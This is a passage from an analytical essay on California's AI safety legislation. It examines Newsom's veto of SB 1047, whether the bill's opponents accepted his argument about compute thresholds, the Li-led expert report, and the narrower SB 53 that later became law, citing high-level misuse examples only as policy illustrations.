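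Ng called it a "fundamental mistake" to regulate technology rather than applications. The L.A. Area Chamber made nearly the same point, objecting that the bill regulated AI technology "rather than its high-risk applications". The chamber's wording was at least close to that of Newsom, who had complained that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". The chamber also objected to compliance costs, legal uncertainty and liability.

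### The nearest echoes of the proxy argument

Mike Capone, chief executive of the data company Qlik, told VentureBeat that, "As Newsom pointed out," smaller models sometimes have "critical decision-making roles", while larger ones handle more of the low-risk tasks. But Newsom had warned that small models might become as dangerous as large ones, and had complained separately that the bill ignored critical decisions. Capone merged the two points, as did the reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana in a summary of the veto message that Mowshowitz quotes. In Capone's version the danger comes from the job that someone gives the model, and he concluded that regulators should look at "contexts and use cases". His description covers a small model that decides who gets a loan, but not one that helps design a pathogen.

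Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, came closer to Newsom's first premise. According to VentureBeat, he noted that the bill's size thresholds were going out of date and would not have captured models like OpenAI's o1, released earlier in September. Much of o1's ability comes from computing for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Ball made a good point that the bill would have missed some models. As VentureBeat reported it, though, he didn't claim that o1 was dangerous or that the law would have given anyone a false sense of security.

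Ball also disliked Newsom's alternative. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that use-based rules already required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that Western governments were "sleepwalking" towards more such rules.

Only Ashwinee Panda endorsed the second premise outright. Panda called Newsom's criticism of the focus on large models "remarkably prescient", and expected many capabilities "that can cause havoc" to appear in small models as more developers copied the distillation methods of the leading laboratories. Panda was making Newsom's argument about danger and adding a mechanism. But Panda had no visible part in the campaign against the bill, and didn't discuss in the quoted post whether the law would have misled the public.

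Ng is the only one of these speakers who came near that part of the argument. He called the measures in SB 1047 "security theater", which usually means precautions that make people feel safer without making them safer. But he thought the measures were theater because the risks had "little basis in science", while Newsom thought the bill would give false reassurance because it left out real dangers. If Ng is right about the risks, people who feel safe from them are wrong only about how much the law contributed to their safety.

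### How much silence proves

The opponents who didn't mention the proxy argument may still have accepted it. A thank-you note has room for one or two reasons, and its writer picks those that suit the occasion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an opponent has a 50 percent chance of accepting the argument, and that one who accepts it has a 20 percent chance of mentioning it in a short statement, while one who rejects it never does. Silence then lowers the probability of acceptance only to about 44 percent. If the chance of a mention is 60 percent in a longer letter that quotes the veto message, silence there lowers the probability to about 29 percent. This is why Ng's omission is stronger evidence of rejection than Andreessen's or LeCun's.

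Some of the people who thanked Newsom may not have read his "false sense of security" argument. The press release announcing the veto and the Axios report both quoted his passage on deployment but left that one out.

Opponents also had a practical reason not to call small models dangerous. Doing so would invite a law on small models, and many of these opponents represented startups or invested in them. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, warned at the time that Newsom seemed to want a bill covering "all" AI models, and that opponents would regret having refused the narrow one. They may have stayed silent because they didn't believe Newsom's argument, or because they agreed but thought it unwise to tell him so. Their short statements don't show which.

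Outside the campaign, many people doubted that Newsom himself believed the argument. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether "one single person in the state of California" believed it was his real reason. Mowshowitz knew of only one person, Ball, who thought Newsom's words were genuine, "for at least some of the words".

### The expert group

The same release from the Office of the Governor of California named three people to help lead the state's next attempt: Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them for "workable guardrails" for deploying generative AI, based on an empirical analysis of where "frontier models" were heading and what risks they carried.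 Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models, roughly the class SB 1047 was written to cover. The release never mentions the smaller, specialized models that Newsom warned about in his veto message, although it faults the bill for failing to offer a "comprehensive solution". The group's report followed in June 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

That day Newsom also signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency services office to assess threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties. Several of the people who thanked him for the veto had called this kind of harm speculative.

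In the release, Li wrote that California needed "scientific evidence to determine how to best foster innovation and mitigate risk", and did not mention SB 1047. Cuéllar spoke of "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment", and Chayes mentioned both "grave harms" and a strong innovation economy. None of the three endorsed or disputed the proxy argument.

Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) noted that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill and had her own AI startup. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, told Politico it was "ironic" to put such outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of designing safeguards. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out "the experts who are building in AI". She added that if a startup founder's role was a conflict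 of interest, so was that of Big Tech leaders, who had always had the biggest role.

She had a point about expertise and about Big Tech's influence. But Newsom had chosen her to help lead the work, not just take part in it, and no Google or Meta executive had that role. Her reply was also about her company and did not address Olle's complaint that Newsom had asked a campaigner against the last bill to help design the next one.

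## Whether welcoming the veto meant accepting its argument

People can consistently welcome a decision while rejecting the reasons for it. A defendant can be glad that a judge threw out the case over a faulty warrant and still think the warrant was valid. So the opponents could thank Newsom for the veto without accepting the proxy argument.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 could miss dangerous small models, and the natural remedy is for the next law to cover them too. That would burden the startups, universities and open-model developers whom most of the opponents wanted to protect, so an opponent who accepted his argument needed a different remedy.

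### Rules about uses, tested on a weapon

The best reply is that regulating how AI is used is a different remedy. A law against AI fraud applies to a fraudster's model whatever its size, and imposes no duties on the developer. Someone who prefers such laws can agree that small models are dangerous and that a compute threshold misses them, and still oppose every duty on developers. This is close to a16z's view. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, defended regulating harmful use rather than the development process.

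The reply works for fraud, but it is weaker when the harm is a small model's ability to help make a weapon. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) recounts how, in 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. A specialized system like this needs far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it is a better example of Newsom's second premise than anything in his veto message.

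A law against using AI to design nerve agents would add little, since making them is already a crime. Rules for high-risk settings, which Newsom wanted, would apply to a hospital or a bank but not to someone running a downloaded model at home. The state could require companies that offer such a model online to screen their customers. That would help, but a company can't know that its model requires customer screening unless somebody has tested what the model can do. The rule would therefore become a duty to evaluate models, which the opponents were trying to avoid.

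A better version of the reply would put the controls after the model has been used. Someone with a list of molecules still has to buy ingredients and make the weapon, and governments can restrict the ingredients no matter which model the buyer consulted. This position is coherent, and it would let an opponent accept that small models are dangerous without supporting regulation of any developer. But it depends on those later controls having few gaps. The same analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders.

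Use-based rules may also burden developers. Mowshowitz expected them to grow into a long list of things that deployers must make their models do or stop them from doing. He doubted that open models would escape these rules, because anyone who releases one makes it available in California.

### Three readings

On the most charitable reading, the opponents shared Newsom's premise that compute is a bad measure of danger but drew a different conclusion. Newsom concluded that SB 1047 covered too little, while Midha concluded that it would soon cover too much and that the law should not regulate models. CalChamber later described its position on SB 1047 in terms that fit this reading.

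The journalist Garrison Lovely was less charitable in Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), arguing that most of the AI industry doesn't want regulation, least of all liability for harms its models cause. Because insiders can't admit this, he wrote, "they make other arguments instead", often against versions of the bill that didn't exist. If he is right, the opponents valued the proxy argument only because it came with a veto.

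Some critics also called Newsom's reason a pretext. Mowshowitz thinks the real causes were some mix of worry about the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. He quotes Kelsey Piper, who believed that Newsom would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. He also quotes Michael Cohen, who pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough, or could have started with large models and widened the law later. Cohen's point is the most persuasive because it doesn't require guessing Newsom's motives. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* also blamed pressure from the technology industry. If the reason was a pretext, the bill's opponents had no cause to fear that Newsom would act on it.

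Lovely's reading is about the opponents and the pretext charge is about Newsom, so both can be true. But they lead to different predictions about a later bill with a compute threshold.

| Reading | Prediction for a later bill with a compute threshold |
|---|---|
| Shared premise | Opponents attack the threshold again, even if the bill's duties are light, and ask for a measure closer to risk |
| Outcome only | Opposition depends on how much the bill costs them, and the threshold hardly matters |
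| Pretext | Newsom signs a bill he finds politically acceptable and doesn't explain why the threshold is now all right |

### What Li's group advised

The expert group that Li co-led published its findings in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, devoted a chapter to "scoping", meaning how a law should decide whom it covers. They distinguished four kinds of threshold:

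- Properties of the developer, such as its number of employees.
- The cost of making the model, in compute, money or data.
- Properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
- The model's impact, such as how many commercial users it has.

Their default advice was to choose the kind that matches the law's purpose. For example, a law meant to spare startups might use revenue, and one meant to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities might use test results. But a developer can measure a model's impact only after release, which is even later than it can test the model. A law that requires precautions during training therefore can't be based on the measures that track risk best.

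The group was unenthusiastic about compute thresholds. Its members wrote that these thresholds "should not be used alone" and, much like Heim and Koessler, that they might serve best as a first filter if lawmakers used them "at all". They called compute a weak predictor of risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. They wrote that compute "may still be the most attractive option", but only compared with other measures of cost, such as money and dataset size. They thought tests of dangerous capabilities were more promising in principle, though nobody had settled which tests to trust.

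So the group accepted Newsom's first premise. It also came close to accepting the second, writing that small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build "potentially risky" models. But the scoping chapter contains nothing like his claim that a compute threshold would falsely reassure the public.

The group had published a draft in March, and every comment it received on compute thresholds acknowledged that the thresholds have significant flaws. The commenters disagreed about whether lawmakers need them anyway, and the final version was more critical of relying on compute alone. Two commenters, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defended compute as a measure that correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, though with exceptions among specialized models. They also thought it plausible that an outdated threshold would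 err in both directions at once, as Newsom had charged.

### The compute threshold returns

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener wrote this bill too, and it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments.

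| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold | Training compute above $100 million | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |
| Type of model | Any | General-purpose only |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
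| Who can change the compute threshold | A state agency | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

By Newsom's own argument, SB 53 is a worse bill than SB 1047. He had warned about "smaller, specialized models", but the new law covers only models that exceed a compute threshold, are trained on broad data and are designed for general use. The drug-design system would therefore be excluded even if training it had taken 10^27 operations.

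SB 53's revenue condition doesn't help catch dangerous models below the compute threshold either. Li's group had advised against using compute alone, and SB 53 does add a second measure, but its main duties apply only to developers that meet both conditions, so the addition can only shrink the set of developers covered. To catch dangerous models below the threshold, a law has to let a model qualify by compute or by something else. The European Union's AI Act, which the group had held up as an example, works this way.

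The legislature narrowed the bill further in its last weeks. In July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the bill covered developers above the compute threshold. Those developers apparently had to report on their smaller general-purpose models as well. The September amendments excluded models below the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

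The committee's staff did not record who asked for which change. The registered opponents included Chamber of Progress, SVLG and the Consumer Technology Association. CalChamber and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Neither a16z nor Meta was on the list.

A year after the veto, Newsom's staff also took part in the talks that produced a narrower bill. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified at the committee's hearing on 11 September that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Newsom's staff may have pressed for other changes and merely accepted the narrowing.

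At the same hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, raised an objection similar to Newsom's earlier one when she asked about dangerous actors with less than $500 million in revenue, who would be "under the radar". Wiener gave a reply that would also have answered much of the veto message. He said that he didn't want to put the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that a law always has to strike a balance.

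### How the opponents responded

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA came closer to Newsom's argument than any major opponent had in 2024. In a joint letter quoted in the committee's analysis, they complained that SB 53 "fails to adequately address the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". They presented this as consistent with their position on SB 1047 and cited the warning from Li's group about small companies. CalChamber had not made this point in its statement on the veto, so that statement did not reliably show what it believed, or at least what it was willing to argue.

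But the letter is about small companies, not small models. The three groups objected to the revenue threshold but not the compute threshold, and asked for rules that covered "all frontier models". Even without the revenue threshold, SB 53 wouldn't have covered their own example, DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek's published figures, its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the compute threshold.

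Large technology companies belong to all three groups, and a revenue threshold puts the main duties on large companies but not on their smaller rivals. The letter also asked for lower penalties and at least 60 days to correct violations. The three groups may have been sincere about small developers, but the change they wanted would also have benefited their biggest members.

Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reported that Chamber of Progress and CCIA urged Newsom to veto the bill. At the committee hearing, Chamber of Progress's representative aligned the group with the comments of its "fellow associations", which is weak evidence that it shared their worry about small developers. A year earlier, it had called the harms at issue "entirely theoretical", and it would be odd to hold both views.

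a16z had the opposite interest in the revenue threshold because it invests in startups. According to Lima-Strong, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, credited the law with "thoughtful provisions" for them. GovTech relayed his remark to Reuters that the biggest danger was the precedent for states to make the rules. The firm's head of AI policy and its chief legal officer had raised a constitutional objection before the signing, as *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a news report, recounts. They argued that many state AI bills risk exceeding the limits on how states can regulate interstate commerce.

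None of these remarks is about the compute threshold, which a16z had called "arbitrary and shifting" in 2024. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the industry's complaints had "shifted to match the updated bill". That is partly reasonable, since the liability rules it had objected to were gone. But the updated bill kept the compute threshold at the same number, so a firm that really thought compute was the wrong measure had as much reason to complain as before.

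This fits Lovely's reading better than the charitable one, though "cared only about the outcome" is too strong for a16z. In both years, the firm held to its principle of regulating uses, not development. That principle suits its investments, but it also gives a16z a reason to oppose any threshold for models, even one that tracks risk well. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, similarly objected to regulation "at the model level" and to a patchwork of state laws in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025).

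Meta changed its position the most. It had opposed SB 1047, but it called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Both bills measured risk the same way, but SB 53 imposed much lighter duties, so Meta probably objected more to SB 1047's duties than to its measure of risk. Meta still did not support state regulation in general. The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) reported that Meta and a16z had pledged $200 million the month before to two political committees that aim to elect AI-friendly politicians. SVLG still worried about "undue burdens", much as it had in 2024.

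Li and the group's other two leaders welcomed SB 53 in a joint statement, printed in the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). They wrote that it "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. They did not comment on its threshold, although Li had called the one in SB 1047 "arbitrary" and her group had just advised against relying on compute. KQED's account of the signing mentions Pelosi only as a critic of SB 1047.

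These reactions to SB 53 all date from 2025, so they can't show whether a16z or Chamber of Progress argued against compute thresholds again in 2026.

### "Greater confidence"

Newsom did not explain the return to a compute threshold when he signed SB 53, and *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) mentions neither compute nor small models. He wrote that Californians could now have "greater confidence that frontier AI models are responsibly developed and deployed", and his office's release praised the law for building public trust. A year earlier, he had objected to a stronger bill with the same compute threshold because it might make people too confident.

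The committee's staff came closest to an official explanation when they wrote that the bill drew on SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the report by Li's group. They conceded that compute might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk, and pointed to the Department of Technology's yearly advice, which starts in 2027 and may recommend measures based on capabilities. This precaution is sensible but weaker than the one in SB 1047, because the department can't change the threshold itself.

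Newsom could defend signing SB 53 on the grounds that it costs developers much less than SB 1047 would have, so he could tolerate a flaw in it that he wouldn't accept in a more expensive law. But this defense works only if cost was the main issue in 2024 and false reassurance was secondary. If people relax equally under either law, the weaker one leaves a larger gap between how safe they feel and how safe they are.

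Newsom's signing of SB 53 supports the charge that his "false sense of security" argument was a pretext. It is weaker evidence against the rest of his veto message, which also asked for expert evidence and objected to stringent standards, because SB 53 followed an expert report and dropped most of those standards. He may have meant those objections and added the one about small models because it sounded tougher on the industry.
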